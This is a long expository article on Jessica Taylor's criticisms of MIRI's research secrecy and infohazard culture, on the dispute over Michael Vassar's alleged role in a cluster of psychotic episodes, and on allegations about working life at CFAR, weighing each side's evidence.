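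The advice's harm to MIRI was easier to see than its benefits. MIRI's strategy depended on how much time was left before human-level AI, and a researcher who disagreed with the leaders about this had no good way to test her view in public. In the advice's defense, a persuasive argument that human-level AI is near might attract money and talent to building it, and an argument that it is far off might make people careless. But forecasts in general can have these effects, and laboratories had their own reasons to think about when it would arrive.

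MIRI also withheld some mathematics about threats and advance commitments. A familiar example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses face. Suppose a driver loses 1 by swerving and each driver loses 10 in a crash. If one driver visibly throws away the steering wheel, the other can only choose between losing 1 and losing 10, so should swerve. But if the other driver has a firm reputation for never yielding, throwing away the wheel causes a crash, so no sensible driver will try it. A theory of rational choice has to specify when an agent should make such commitments and when it should refuse to give in to them.

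According to Taylor, MIRI's leaders were studying general models in which agents bind themselves in advance and extort each other, and they treated the details as an infohazard. She links this to Yudkowsky's hostile reaction, years earlier, to "Roko's basilisk", a LessWrong post about a future AI that might punish people who had known about it and not helped to create it. She says the leaders mostly didn't specify what harm they feared from the mathematics. The basic logic of the game of Chicken has long been public, so any danger must have lain in the details, which outsiders cannot examine.

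### Torture scenarios as part of the job

Taylor inferred that thinking about AI-caused torture was part of her job from the role such scenarios played in MIRI's discussions of strategy. *Occupational Infohazards* gives several examples. On Arbital, a website for explaining difficult ideas, Yudkowsky had written about an AI that pursues the exact opposite of human values, perhaps because of a simple error. He considered the risk serious enough to justify precautions, such as never giving an AI a full description of human values, or adjusting the description so that its opposite would be less terrible. Soares had talked about "hellscapes" that could follow from a near miss. An AI might learn that consciousness matters to people but misunderstand nearly everything else they value, and so create vast numbers of conscious beings with awful lives. Taylor remembers him drawing a graph in which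 the value of the future was about zero if an AI had little grasp of human values, negative if it nearly grasped them, and positive only if it grasped them extremely well.

Soares recalled mentioning fates worse than death rarely, in passing, and mainly when someone else had brought them up. He said he would grant that a near miss could be worse than death, then explain why he didn't worry about it. He argued that so few of the many possible goals are anywhere near human values that a civilization able to get an AI that close could almost certainly get it exactly right. He compared this to an archer who can hit a quarter on the far side of the moon and so can presumably hit a dime. He said he had never thought about such fates in detail and recommended that others not do so either. Taylor answered that she did not distinguish between "mentioning" something and "talking about" it, and did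 not remember raising the subject herself.

Soares conceded that he had used vivid words on purpose, at least in private, because he disliked the pressure to talk about AIs that break a lamp while vacuuming instead of AIs that consume the galaxy. He had thought the only reason to use milder examples was to look respectable to older AI researchers. He had since learned that frank talk of enormous disasters might trigger psychotic episodes in people predisposed to them, which he found a much better reason to avoid such talk.

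A former colleague who had left MIRI at the same time as Taylor, for much the same reasons, also rejected her description of the job. This person said nobody would have thought that picturing the details of torture could help research, and that people would generally have frowned on it. Another commenter guessed that most researchers thought of such outcomes as just a very large negative number. When questioned, Taylor predicted that MIRI's researchers would call the scenarios relevant to their work but perhaps not something they specifically needed to think about. She still believed it was hard to judge an abstract claim about suffering without imagining a particular case.

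That leaves a weaker claim than the heading in Taylor's essay, which says that thinking about extreme AI torture scenarios was part of her job. The subject came up at work, and a conscientious person could feel obliged to take it seriously, but nobody seems to have assigned it. The former colleague thought other pressures mattered far more. One was the burden of responsibility for the far future, together with the belief that MIRI was essential to it. Another was that people they respected had decided the world would end very soon and were "making it extremely difficult for us to check their work". An outside observer agreed that this had done real harm to the community. The colleague's account is good support for Taylor's complaint about secrecy, because the colleague was disputing what she said about the torture scenarios.

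### "The pieces are already out there"

Taylor says Soares told her that the pieces needed for human-level AI probably already existed and somebody only had to put them together. By her account, he would not explain how, saying that would be dangerous, but encouraged her to work it out herself and said she was capable of it. Even with her training in AI, Taylor considered this "a completely ridiculous expectation". She compared it to a class whose final project is to design a working human-level AI, with no hints from the teacher or other students.

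She took Soares to mean that he had a design himself. She reasoned that throughout the history of AI people have proposed designs that don't work, so another one wouldn't show that the pieces already existed. The exercise could support his claim only if the design would work, and sharing one that didn't would not be dangerous. She thought he was asking her to pretend to have dangerous knowledge as a condition of joining an inner circle.

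Soares recalled a conversation in which Taylor argued that human-level AI would not arrive in their lifetimes. He thought nobody could be confident of this without knowing what was still missing, and he said in exasperation that, for all anyone knew, researchers had already published every necessary insight. He meant this to test her confidence and did not think it especially likely. He also recalled advising MIRI's researchers for years to open a text file every six months or so and try to sketch a program for a safe AI, ignoring limits on computing power, to see where they got stuck. He suspected that he had mentioned this exercise to Taylor in shorthand, perhaps soon after MIRI made nondisclosure its default, and that she had heard it as a request to build human-level AI alone. He had never believed that she could produce a workable design, and he had never meant to imply that he had one.

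Taylor added his denials to her essay but maintained that her interpretation had been reasonable at the time, especially as he was also talking about AI arriving within 20 years. Her summary also originally overstated the episode, saying she had been told that MIRI already knew of a working design. After a commenter pointed out that the conversation she described did not go that far, she changed the summary to say that the exchange implied this.

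Soares's explanation of what he meant is more plausible, because the exercise makes sense as a way to find gaps in one's understanding but not as a serious request for a finished design. But that doesn't mean Taylor was careless. In an ordinary workplace she could have asked him what he knew, or asked a colleague whether he said this to everyone. She wrote that asking more questions had felt "expensive" because the situation was so stressful. The secrecy made it worse, since a refusal to explain would have looked the same whether Soares had a dangerous idea or none.

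### A fear Taylor would have bet against

Taylor also had what she calls "paranoid fantasies" about a MIRI executive assassinating her. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, she says these fantasies reflected a cognitive error and that, if asked, she would have bet strongly against an assassination. Her research on extortion shaped the fear, and she thought about how different decision theories would respond to a person with a gun. She did seriously fear other kinds of retaliation. When she mentioned possibly blowing the whistle on MIRI, an acquaintance suggested she talk to Chelsea Manning, who had gone to prison for leaking American military documents.

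In December she gave a further reason for the fear. A Google employee on the edge of the community had told her a rumor that researchers at the Singularity Institute, MIRI's predecessor, had once discussed assassinating AI researchers who came too close to building human-level AI. She had not heard any such discussion herself and did not describe it as a plan for immediate action. But she reasoned that people who sincerely believed a rival project would kill everyone might act on that belief, so a researcher who leaked dangerous information would face a small but real risk. She thought the alternative was that MIRI's statements were posturing.

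This argument depends on a secondhand rumor with no named source. The MIRI employee who had not overlapped with Taylor objected that she reported the rumor and then, within a paragraph, treated the discussions as fact. Taylor replied that she had thought the rumor unlikely to be false, partly because of a later conversation about it with someone at MIRI, but she didn't say what that person had told her. She admitted to Soares that her idea of the threat had been "pretty wrong" and had frightened her more than necessary. Nothing she describes is evidence that anyone at MIRI threatened her or meant to harm her. The summary of her December essay, which says she "had reason to fear for my life" if she published some criticisms, is much too strong.

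### When the evidence for secrecy is secret

Taylor gives the general argument behind these complaints in *Occupational Infohazards*. MIRI asked a great deal of its employees and donors because of extraordinary claims about how much good it might do. They couldn't check those claims because MIRI withheld its research as dangerous, and without knowing what the research contained, they couldn't judge whether it really was dangerous. So they had to take the leaders' word for both the value of the work and the need to hide it. Taylor calls this a "black hole" that took in money and information but never let out a sufficient reason for its existence. She says MIRI was in effect asking its supporters to submit to its leaders' personal authority.

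Leaders would keep quiet whether they had found something dangerous or were bluffing, so outsiders can infer very little from their silence. Taylor objected that people with secret knowledge can still prove they have it. In the 15th and 16th centuries, mathematicians guarded their methods but won public contests by solving problems their rivals could not. She says Soares and others at MIRI neither won bets nor produced persuasive arguments, and used an impression of superior knowledge to dismiss people who disagreed. A commenter answered that somebody who knew how to build human-level AI would have good reason not to advertise it.

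In November 2018, more than a year after Taylor had left, MIRI publicly explained its decision "to default to nondisclosure on new results" (*November 2018 Newsletter*, 2018). The full statement, *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018), described the aim of the research as "deconfusion", which means learning to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. Mathematicians before Georg Cantor, for example, were confused about infinity, and his concepts later let ordinary students reason about it clearly. Soares hoped that MIRI could do the same for ideas such as "optimization" before anyone built an AI powerful enough to make confusion about them fatal.

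One of the new projects shows why MIRI might want to keep its results private. Its researchers were looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the method developers use to train neural networks by gradually adjusting a model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. They wanted something just as widely applicable but easier to understand and control. If they had succeeded, other people might have used the new method to build more powerful AI without regard for safety. Soares said in his reply to Taylor that safety work sometimes overlaps with capabilities work, and that researchers should not, as a strong default, publish capabilities insights. A published idea can't be taken back, so a cautious researcher may reasonably withhold ten harmless results to avoid releasing one harmful one.

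But the 2018 statement also confirms an important part of Taylor's argument. Soares wrote that for the moment people would have to judge the progress mostly by abstract arguments, with only weak support from practical demonstrations. He guessed that most outsiders would see no practical use in the work, and he gave no technical details, although he was inviting engineers to join. He could offer them MIRI's record, including published ideas such as logical induction. Anyone could examine that record, and it was real evidence of ability, but not evidence that the new, unpublished research was going well.

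Even a good case for keeping results from outsiders may not justify keeping them from colleagues. The essay *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* describes the appeal of a single organization where the best researchers can share ideas with each other without spreading dangerous ones outside it. It says MIRI had not achieved this. If Taylor remembers the rule about asking colleagues correctly, she was treated as an outsider even while working in the office. Secrecy also limited the outside criticism MIRI received. Kmett, a researcher there, did some of his work publicly because he needed far more outside feedback than he could get working in secret. His case also supports Soares's statement that researchers could choose to work publicly.

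Taylor thought MIRI had its priorities wrong. If safety researchers slow their own work to avoid helping competitors who continue at full speed, they may lose the race because of their secrecy. A friend of hers who visited MIRI concluded that it cared less about getting a safe AI built than about not being responsible for an unsafe one. Whether this is fair depends on how much MIRI's unpublished ideas would have helped other laboratories, which is again hard to check.

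### The admission of 2020

In 2018 Soares had written that "none of us expect this research to die soon", but two years later it had mostly ended. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Malo Bourgon, then its chief operating officer, reported "limited progress" in the research that its leaders had been most excited about. The update also quotes Soares as saying that the new directions had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in them to keep them as their main focus. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that it was scaling the work back and looking for other approaches.

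Taylor cites the 2020 statement as evidence that she was right about Soares and that he had no workable design for human-level AI in 2017. A commenter agreed with her conclusion but pointed out that the statement doesn't support it, because someone could know how to build such an AI without knowing how to make it safe. Soares's own denial is much better evidence for her conclusion.

The admission supports her larger argument in a different way, because donors and new employees had accepted the hopeful account of 2018 largely on trust and had little chance of seeing the trouble before the leaders announced it. Bourgon had projected a budget of $6.4 million to $7.4 million for 2020, which was considerable for a small nonprofit. But the failure of MIRI's main research effort doesn't show that secrecy caused it, or that secrecy was unnecessary, since research that fails to make AI safe might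 still help somebody make it more powerful. The leaders also admitted the failure when they could have kept hinting at progress, which nobody outside could have disproved. That makes it less likely that they were deliberately pretending to have hidden knowledge, though it was no help to a researcher trying to judge them in 2017.

Taylor had another reason to doubt the leaders' word. MIRI had published a friendly blog post about the founding of OpenAI, which she considered misleading. Soares had defended it to her in 2017 by saying that "excited" can describe any strong feeling, not only a pleasant one. In his reply in December 2021, he said he had been hopeful about some of the people involved but worried about the project, and had expressed only the hope because the post was an official announcement. He now thought this was a mistake, credited Taylor with noticing it early, and said that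 MIRI's public posts should have been fully candid. This is one of his most important concessions, because an organization that asks people to take some claims on trust needs to be especially reliable in the claims they can check.

Soares conceded less about dissent inside MIRI. Taylor wrote that its leaders systematically discouraged her from talking to people who doubted that MIRI was serious, which made it harder for her to consider that they might be right. Soares remembered telling her that he had little intellectual respect for some of the people she talked to, but said he always added that she didn't have to agree. He acknowledged that this could still sound discouraging coming from an employer.

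### From closed research to public campaigning

MIRI still made some of its work public, even in its quietest years. It continued some of its older mathematical research, and in 2020 it published Scott Garrabrant's *Cartesian Frames* and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel's *Infra-Bayesianism*, both substantial pieces of theory. But it said little to the wider public. In October 2021, a commenter complained that MIRI could not decide whether it was a research organization or a campaigning one. Another replied, in the thread under Soares's comment, that it obviously did research, because it "basically hasn't said anything for the last 4 years".

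That answer would no longer work, because in January 2024 MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that research on AI safety was very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI therefore turned toward policy and public communication to try to slow AI development. One reader of the update welcomed the change but wondered whether a staff hired for technical ability and optimism about solving the problem could carry it out. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that calls for an international halt to the development of superhuman AI. More recently MIRI's website has been promoting a documentary, *The AI Doc*.

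In 2017 Taylor's colleagues worried that a blog post about timelines might hasten the end of the world. By 2026 MIRI was trying to get as many people as possible to talk about the danger. Its leaders still believe the stakes are extreme and, if anything, have become more pessimistic. But a campaign has to persuade strangers, so MIRI now makes its case with arguments anyone can read and dispute, and depends much less on unpublished discoveries that supporters must take on trust.

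## The dispute over Michael Vassar's influence

Taylor traced her psychosis largely to frightening ideas at MIRI and the secrecy around them. Scott Alexander thought she had left out the main cause. In a comment on *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, he wrote that most, and maybe all, of the people who had fallen ill were involved either with Michael Vassar's circle or with the group around Ziz, a blogger who had broken with CFAR. He considered Ziz's group an offshoot of Vassar's. He thought MIRI and CFAR were connected to the crises mainly because Vassar's circle recruited from the same social network.

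Taylor's explanation implied that MIRI and CFAR had to change how they treated people, while Alexander's implied that the most useful step was to warn people about Vassar and his friends.

### Alexander's comment

Alexander called the circle "the Vassarites". By his account, they believed that ordinary society was corrupt, conformist and traumatizing, and that people had to "jailbreak" themselves from it by having hard conversations, breaking down the self and, at least sometimes, taking a lot of psychedelic drugs. He wrote that Vassar thought MIRI and CFAR were as bad as everyone else, which was especially galling to Vassar because they had had a chance to be better. According to Alexander, Vassar had tried to jailbreak many people connected with the two organizations by making them paranoid about MIRI and CFAR and persuading them to take drugs.

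Alexander said this often led to borderline psychosis, which the circle mostly counted as a success. He said it occasionally led to full psychosis, and that the circle then discouraged people from getting treatment because it considered psychiatrists especially corrupt.

Alexander qualified these charges. He had no hard evidence for some of them, and he said that as a psychiatrist he was "obviously biased". He liked Vassar, who had been very kind to him, and didn't think Vassar caused psychosis on purpose. He added that many smart people had worked with Vassar and stayed well. He had excluded Vassar from his blog's meetups, partly for these reasons, but saw no need to ostracize him except perhaps from situations full of vulnerable people. His main advice was to say no if Vassar or someone close to him offered drugs and a talk about how corrupt the world is.

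The circle had no membership list, so "involved with the Vassarites" is a loose description. A later comment on *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* compared the circle to a much smaller version of the startup scene. People in it shared concepts and vocabulary, and Vassar's only authority over them came from his reputation and persuasiveness.

Alexander and Taylor also disagreed about whether psychosis could be useful. Taylor had written that with enough support a person could use it to explore new perceptions, though she granted that it usually turns out badly today. She had cited the psychiatrist R. D. Laing, who tried to find meaning in psychotic experience. Alexander replied that psychosis is bad, and that believing otherwise had a lot to do with how Vassar's circle caused it. He thought people at MIRI had been right to worry when Taylor talked about demons and auras, and right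 to point her toward ordinary medical treatment, as he guessed they had.

Taylor took this partly as a threat. She recalled Alexander once telling her that, in his professional opinion, anyone who had had a psychotic break should take antipsychotics for life. She had gained weight quickly on those drugs, and her friends had noticed that her mind worked less well, though she didn't think short-term use had been bad for her. She had also been very afraid that someone would commit her to a hospital for saying strange things. Alexander later clarified that talk of demons might be a symptom of psychosis, and that the psychosis was the emergency.

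### The votes

Taylor wrote in *Occupational Infohazards*, her second essay, that her first had a score above +200 before Alexander commented. By the time she wrote the second, in December 2021, the first essay's score had fallen to +61, while his comment had +382. She concluded that people thought he had discredited her and that his comment was worth more than her essay. She also reported that Yudkowsky, among others, had called her omission of Vassar's role a large oversight, "to the point of being misleading".

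Her essay did name Vassar, as someone she was collaborating with, who assessed the strengths and weaknesses of leaders at MIRI and CFAR. But she said only in the comments that three of the people who went to psychiatric hospitals, including her, had been talking with him a lot, and that she had once taken a psychedelic with him. Yudkowsky's criticism was fair on this point, because an essay about the causes of several breakdowns should have included both facts, even if she was right that Vassar was not the main cause.

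The scores are poor evidence about who was right. LessWrong gives more weight to the votes of established users, so a score of +382 does not mean that 382 people voted for the comment. A reader might also vote for a comment because it raised something important, without believing all of it. LessWrong's moderators recognized the problem and, with Taylor's consent, tested separate votes for overall quality and agreement on the comments under her second essay. In the discussion of *Experimental Two-Axis Voting*, one of them said that threads like this one tended to go badly under the existing system.

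### Evidence against Vassar

Another commenter had spent a few hours looking into each of the three psychotic breaks they knew of, and believed that all three people had spent a lot of time around Vassar, in some cases after taking psychedelics. The commenter also reported threats: Vassar had allegedly said that he hoped someone would be guillotined, and that he would do everything he could to set activists on that person to destroy their life. The commenter had heard some such statements directly and others secondhand, and said the threats made dealing with Vassar much more stressful. The commenter thought Vassar's circle kept people in line through fear of such punishment.

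The same commenter, who had learned useful things from Vassar, estimated a roughly 60 percent chance that he mostly used the ordinary methods of an abusive, cult-like group, adding the message that everybody outside it was crazy and evil. The commenter gave about a 15 percent chance to a kinder explanation, which Taylor had passed on from an acquaintance. The acquaintance had heard that Vassar was "mind-controlling" people into a cult, went to meet him, and decided that he was actually helping people out of cults by making them notice things they were avoiding.

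Taylor knew of four people who had gone to hospital and one who had gone to jail. By her count, three of the five had talked significantly with Vassar. The commenter at first counted four, including the person who went to jail. Someone who had helped with that person's legal defense replied that the person had spent time with Vassar's friends but had probably met Vassar only once, casually. The commenter conceded that this made Vassar's role less clear.

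Interpreting the figure of three out of five requires knowing how many people in the same part of the scene talked with Vassar just as much and stayed well. Alexander said there were many but gave no number.

Alexander had also watched one milder case more closely, that of the writer Zack Davis. In 2019, Alexander emailed Vassar's friends, accused them of making Davis's problems worse and asked them to leave him alone until he felt a little better. According to Alexander, they replied that it was correct to be upset on learning that your whole society is corrupt. This is evidence of how the circle treated someone in distress, but it comes from one side of a private exchange. Another commenter remembered that people around Vassar often brought up, for no obvious reason, how bad involuntary commitment is. By the time one of them became psychotic, that person already distrusted psychiatrists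 and anyone who might call one.

Alexander relied heavily on Ziz's blog, which described the same group of psychoses as Taylor's essay. He thought Ziz was more accurate than Taylor because she connected the psychoses with Vassar. The word "jailbreak" also came from Ziz, and Alexander didn't know whether Vassar used it. Two of the people Ziz wrote about corrected her. Davis said he was the source of the story that Vassar got him out of a psychiatric ward, and that he was "crazy at the time" and credited Vassar with abilities Vassar didn't have. The hospital had discharged him normally. Devi Borg, who had also been psychotic, corrected a rumor about her personal life. At least part of Ziz's account therefore came from people who were ill when they supplied it, and Alexander had repeated it without checking with them.

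Alexander also pointed out that Taylor and Ziz had each tried to start a group opposed to MIRI and CFAR, and that breakdowns followed both times. He said this was no coincidence, because Vassar had tried to influence both of them. But their discontent could also have come first, since someone who is already unhappy with an organization will naturally look for its critics. Taylor says this happened to her. By her account, she had sensed that people around her were harming her or MIRI's mission before she talked with Vassar, and discussing it with him was a relief.

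### What Davis, Borg and Taylor said

Davis told Alexander that Alexander was being unfair. Davis had a psychotic break in February 2017, and he said Vassar "had nothing to do with causing" it. He had often talked with Vassar about the failures of MIRI, CFAR and the community, which he thought was normal to do about institutions he had helped build. Vassar had sometimes recommended cannabis and psilocybin, but Davis had always refused because of his psychiatric history. Davis had searched his emails from Vassar for "jailbreak" and found nothing. Vassar visited him in the hospital, which Davis called "incredibly helpful".

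Davis's testimony supports Alexander on one important point, that Vassar recommended psychedelics to a man with a history of psychiatric problems. Davis considers such drugs very risky. Alexander still thought the circle had harmed Davis. He hadn't been around for the crisis in 2017, but said their emails from that April made him suspicious.

Borg blamed her psychosis mainly on her own "very casual drug use", and wrote that even Vassar had chided her for it. Other conversations in the scene had hurt her, but she didn't consider them a main cause either. Her account is hard to fit with the idea that Vassar pushed drugs on everyone he talked to. He may have recommended a drug to one friend and told another to cut down.

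Taylor answered Alexander point by point in *Occupational Infohazards*. She wrote that she had been taking psychedelics before she talked with Vassar extensively, and that she believed they were common in the scene. One friend had told her something like "CFAR can't legally recommend that you try" a certain psychedelic, "but...". She agreed that Vassar thinks psychedelics and tough conversations can help people grow, and said this view was becoming mainstream. She answered the charge that his circle discouraged treatment by saying that the friends who sent her to a psychiatric institution had been in touch with him when they made that decision.

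She also cited a text message that Vassar sent Davis on October 9, 2017, in which he worried about breakdowns. The message is useful evidence against the claim that he saw full psychosis as a success, because he wrote it at the time of her crisis, four years before Alexander's comment. It is weaker evidence about his view of milder states, because Taylor acknowledges that Vassar thinks a mind somewhat inclined toward psychosis can be good for some intellectual work. She adds that Alexander and many academics think so too.

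Taylor's strongest counterexample was that at least two former MIRI employees had become psychotic in recent years without talking significantly with either Vassar or Ziz. If so, people around MIRI could fall ill without Vassar's influence, but he could still have contributed to other cases. She also argued that there was no reason to single out Vassar, because the people who fell ill had also talked with Salamon, read Yudkowsky's advice on how to organize one's mind, and read Alexander's fiction about hell. This argument is less convincing. Nearly everyone in the scene had read Yudkowsky, including those who stayed well, so his writing can't explain why these particular people broke down, whereas far fewer people were close to Vassar.

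The account of the person who went to jail partly supports each side. They had spoken very little with Vassar himself, but they remembered him saying that their "pattern must be erased from the world" after they defended effective altruism. Most of his influence reached them through someone else in his circle. During the episode they filled a notebook with statements that Vassar was God and that he was the Devil. They also believed that someone associated with him had given them LSD, which they no longer believe but can't entirely rule out. Two people who looked into it found no evidence of drugs. They did not blame Vassar directly, because they thought he could hardly have foreseen what happened. But they thought his intense way of challenging people's picture of reality could do harm, and they hoped he had become more careful.

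Taylor replied that she had also had the thought "Michael Vassar is God", on a drug trip earlier in 2017, and that the trip was a good one and did not make her paranoid. Several people at the time thought he was unusually insightful, and she suggested that he had extra influence in the community because he had helped to set it up. Two people having the same unusual thought in the same year shows that he was important to people in that part of the scene, but not that he tried to bring this about.

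### Alexander's update

Alexander later updated his comment after talking to Vassar, who disagreed with him. They agreed that there had been a cluster of related psychoses around 2017 in the same broad part of the rationalist social network. That part contained many trans women, many mathematically minded people and some people Vassar had influenced, although Vassar "may not have been a central member". They had not yet worked out who fell ill first or how the problems spread. Alexander still suspected that Vassar had unwittingly come up with ideas that others passed on. Vassar denied this and promised him a fuller account.

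The updated claim is much weaker than the original. According to the original comment, Vassar was actively making people paranoid and persuading them to take drugs. The update says only that he may have had some ideas that did harm after others adopted them, and that he may have been near the edge of the group. But the original text remained above the update, so the comment's high score does not show which version readers believed.

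One commenter who had met Vassar suggested how ideas alone could do such damage. Vassar argued persuasively that effective altruist organizations were not doing what they said they were doing. Many people in the scene thought they were good people because they worked on effective altruism or AI safety. If Vassar convinced them that this work was a sham, they might conclude that they were evil, a thought the commenter had seen in several accounts of psychosis. This explanation does not require Vassar to have had special powers. It also fits with Taylor's, because Vassar's criticism would be most dangerous to people whom MIRI or CFAR had already taught to see themselves as responsible for the future of the world.

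### Taylor's dilemma

Taylor objected more generally that people in the thread were congratulating the community on being saner than Leverage Research, whose members had isolated each other for fear of harmful mental "objects". Yet some of the same people wanted to isolate Vassar because talking with him supposedly made people psychotic. She asked how much one person could subtly influence another's mind, and argued that the answer would be awkward for Alexander whether it was a lot or a little.

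If such influence is small, Leverage was wrong to worry about objects, but the charge against Vassar also fails. In that case, he can't have caused psychosis through occasional conversations, especially in someone who mostly talked to his friends, and people are making up grandiose claims to scapegoat him. If the influence is large, the charge is plausible, but so are some of Leverage's fears, and it makes sense to study the phenomenon even if the first attempts use odd words like "auras". Taylor added that a large effect would also undermine the liberal assumption that adults can decide for themselves whom to listen to.

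Alexander admitted he was "somewhat inconsistent" and said he preferred that to forcing a consistent view too early. He hated conceding that cults are possible, because people can use the idea to justify kidnapping and "deprogramming" someone who has merely changed religion. But Heaven's Gate, whose members died in a mass suicide, had convinced him that reason doesn't always get people out of a bad group. He thought his claim about Vassar was closer to believing in cults than to believing in demonic energies. He also denied that he wanted to isolate Vassar from his friends.

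A third participant thought Taylor had missed the possibility that people differ enormously in their power to harm others, so that it would be reasonable to worry about 0.01 percent of them and silly to worry about the rest. If Vassar was one of those few, Alexander's position was consistent. Taylor answered that there must still be some mechanism, which would be worth understanding, and that a few people at Leverage might have the same ability. She said they had learned from bodyworkers who could produce strong mental effects with a light touch on the back, and that she had felt strange effects herself in sessions with former Leverage members.

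The percentages were only an illustration, but 0.01 percent of a community of several thousand is less than one person. It would be quite a coincidence if Vassar and several people at Leverage all had such a rare gift, unless the scene attracted people who had it.

The dilemma is strongest against anyone who mocked Leverage and then spoke of Vassar as if he could drive people mad simply by talking. It is weaker against Alexander, because the size of an effect is little evidence of how it comes about. A persuasive man can make friends distrust their colleagues and doctors, and can recommend a drug that is dangerous for some of them. These are familiar ways to do harm, and someone can believe in them without believing that one person can plant a hostile process in another's mind. The two beliefs differ in whether anyone can describe the steps. Alexander could describe some of them, but he admitted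 that he didn't know how it happened, and that from the outside it looked like "having a nice interesting conversation".

Other commenters argued about what would follow if he was right. One said that an adult who can't be trusted to decide whether to spend time with Vassar already needs a caretaker, and that shielding "vulnerable people" from him would take away their freedom to choose their friends. Alexander answered that manipulation sometimes affects people as strongly as an addictive drug, and that such exceptions don't show that people in general are unfit to be free. He advised people to turn down the drugs and the talk, but left the choice to them.

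### Did Vassar seek out people at risk?

Davis suggested that the pattern might instead come from Vassar's choice of friends. Vassar had once told him that he looked for people high in "psychoticism", a personality trait that the psychologist Hans Eysenck linked to nonconformity and, more controversially, to a risk of psychosis. If Vassar chose such friends, more of them than usual would become psychotic even if he did nothing to cause it, just as a heart specialist's patients have more heart attacks than other people. Alexander partly accepted this view. He thought the simplest version of his own claim was that Vassar was very good at spotting people on the verge of psychosis and then suggested drugs to them.

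One reader took Davis's report as proof that Vassar did this deliberately, but softened the comment after Davis objected. Davis argued that everyone looks for a receptive audience. Yudkowsky's admirers had spent $28,000 on giving copies of his Harry Potter novel to winners of mathematics contests, and Davis said a hostile critic could describe this as filling clever teenagers' heads with scary stories about a robot apocalypse. Another commenter replied that contest winners are better than most people at judging arguments of any kind, whereas people with a certain temperament may only be more inclined to accept a particular conclusion. The commenter thought Davis would probably have objected if people who expected human-level AI soon had gone looking for listeners prone to apocalyptic terror.

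This explanation considerably weakens the statistical case against Vassar, but it makes some of his behavior look worse. A person who knows that his friends are unusually prone to psychosis has more reason than most to avoid recommending psychedelics to them. In 2025, *Adele Lopez's Shortform* made a related point about the whole community. It accepted that the community attracted vulnerable people, but argued that even among them psychosis has triggers and does not occur at random, and that a group that knows it is prone to psychosis should take particular care.

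A former associate of Vassar's met him at about 18, during a gap year, and worked with him on a political project in New York that failed. The experience left the associate irritable and misanthropic for a while. He wrote that Vassar had "induced mental damage" in him but had also taught him true things, and that he was now much happier. He believed that Vassar couldn't communicate in any other way. A second commenter disagreed, saying that Vassar tended to talk at people instead of with them but could learn to watch their reactions. This commenter thought that treating Vassar as a force of nature let him off too lightly.

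### The 2026 accusation

In 2026 a pseudonymous LessWrong user published *Evil is bad actually*, a much harsher attack on Vassar and one of his associates. The author alleges that Vassar draws people in by being interesting, and that he threatens, intimidates and tries to psychologically destabilize those who oppose him, which regularly leads to mental health crises. The author blames the conduct of Vassar and the associate for one suicide among people the author knew, and suspects it played an indirect role in a second. The author also blames it for their own psychosis years earlier and for that of at least two other people. The condition of a friend who had recently been in contact with Vassar prompted the post, though the author admits to not knowing exactly what happened to the friend.

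The post relies partly on older material. It quotes Ziz, who wrote that Vassar and another man spent eight hours shouting at and manipulating her, and that Vassar offered her a loan if she would sign a "personhood contract". It also quotes a tweet in which Yudkowsky wrote that when "MichaelV and co." try to have several people yell at him at once, he finds it funny and doesn't feel pressured. The tweet is stronger evidence than much of the rest, because Yudkowsky knew Vassar well and had not been ill. It supports the claim that the circle sometimes used group pressure, and suggests that the effect depended heavily on the target.

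Several readers asked for specifics. One wanted to know about "something Vassar has actually done" rather than a general description of such behavior. Another asked why the author relied on fragments of other people's stories despite having dealt with Vassar personally. A defender of the post replied that complaints from five people suggest a pattern, while five complaints from one person might only mean that two people don't get along. Others thought that criticizing the way victims speak would discourage them from coming forward. Someone asked how much of the damage the author blamed on Vassar and how much on the associate, which makes a large difference to the case against Vassar.

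The author anticipates one objection by saying that many of the sources "ended up looking kinda insane", and explains this as a strategy of pushing potential critics until they discredit themselves. That could happen, but if both coherent and incoherent testimony count as signs of Vassar's guilt, no testimony could count in his favor. One reader proposed a simpler explanation, that Vassar thinks in conspiratorial ways and attracts similar people, who are easy to push into a breakdown. Another repeated the argument from 2021 that he is drawn to people already in crisis. The cases may also overlap with those that Alexander and Taylor argued about, since the author says they first tried to raise the alarm in 2017 and became psychotic afterward.

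By then much of the community had shut Vassar out. A member of the team that runs LessWrong said the team had not invited him to its own events for many years, probably since 2021, though organizations that rent its Berkeley venue, Lighthaven, choose their own guests. One commenter said he still turned up at events whose organizers had banned him. Another met him at a party at Lighthaven in 2025 and stayed to see whether he matched his reputation, but found him neither especially insightful nor manipulative and wondered why people liked talking to him. The commenter acknowledged that Vassar had been slightly drunk and had wanted nothing from them.

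## Debugging and circling at CFAR

The argument about Vassar prompted an anonymous commenter, "PhoenixFriend", to write about CFAR itself in the thread under *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. PhoenixFriend found it "highly distressing" that CFAR's defenders singled out Vassar for recommending drugs, and alleged that psychedelic use was common among CFAR's leaders. Most of the comment was about working life at CFAR, including debugging that staff could hardly avoid, compulsory circling, and a habit of deferring to Anna Salamon.

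The comment no longer appears in the thread and survives only in passages others quoted. At least five people who had worked at CFAR replied to it. Duncan Sabien was on the staff from October 2015 to October 2018 and ran the main workshops for about the last two years. Davis Kingsley worked there full-time from 2014 to 2016 and part-time afterward. A third, apparently Eli Tyre, was there from 2016 to 2020. Salamon wrote the longest reply.

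PhoenixFriend began the comment by claiming to be a CFAR employee who feared retribution. Some readers doubted this, including someone who had worked at CFAR for most of the previous five years and found the comment too inaccurate to believe. Another commenter confirmed privately that PhoenixFriend was a past or present employee. Several people guessed that PhoenixFriend had left CFAR and had written in the present tense either to sound better informed or to hide their identity. PhoenixFriend later edited the comment. Salamon thought she knew who PhoenixFriend was, and believed they were describing their own experiences and guesses accurately, even where she thought the general claims were wrong.

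### Alexander's retraction

PhoenixFriend also wrote that at least four people who had worked with CFAR or MIRI became psychotic without having listened to Vassar's ideas about society. Alexander asked for their names in private. After interviewing many of the people involved, he wrote in the same part of the thread that he had been "wrong about Michael making people psychotic".

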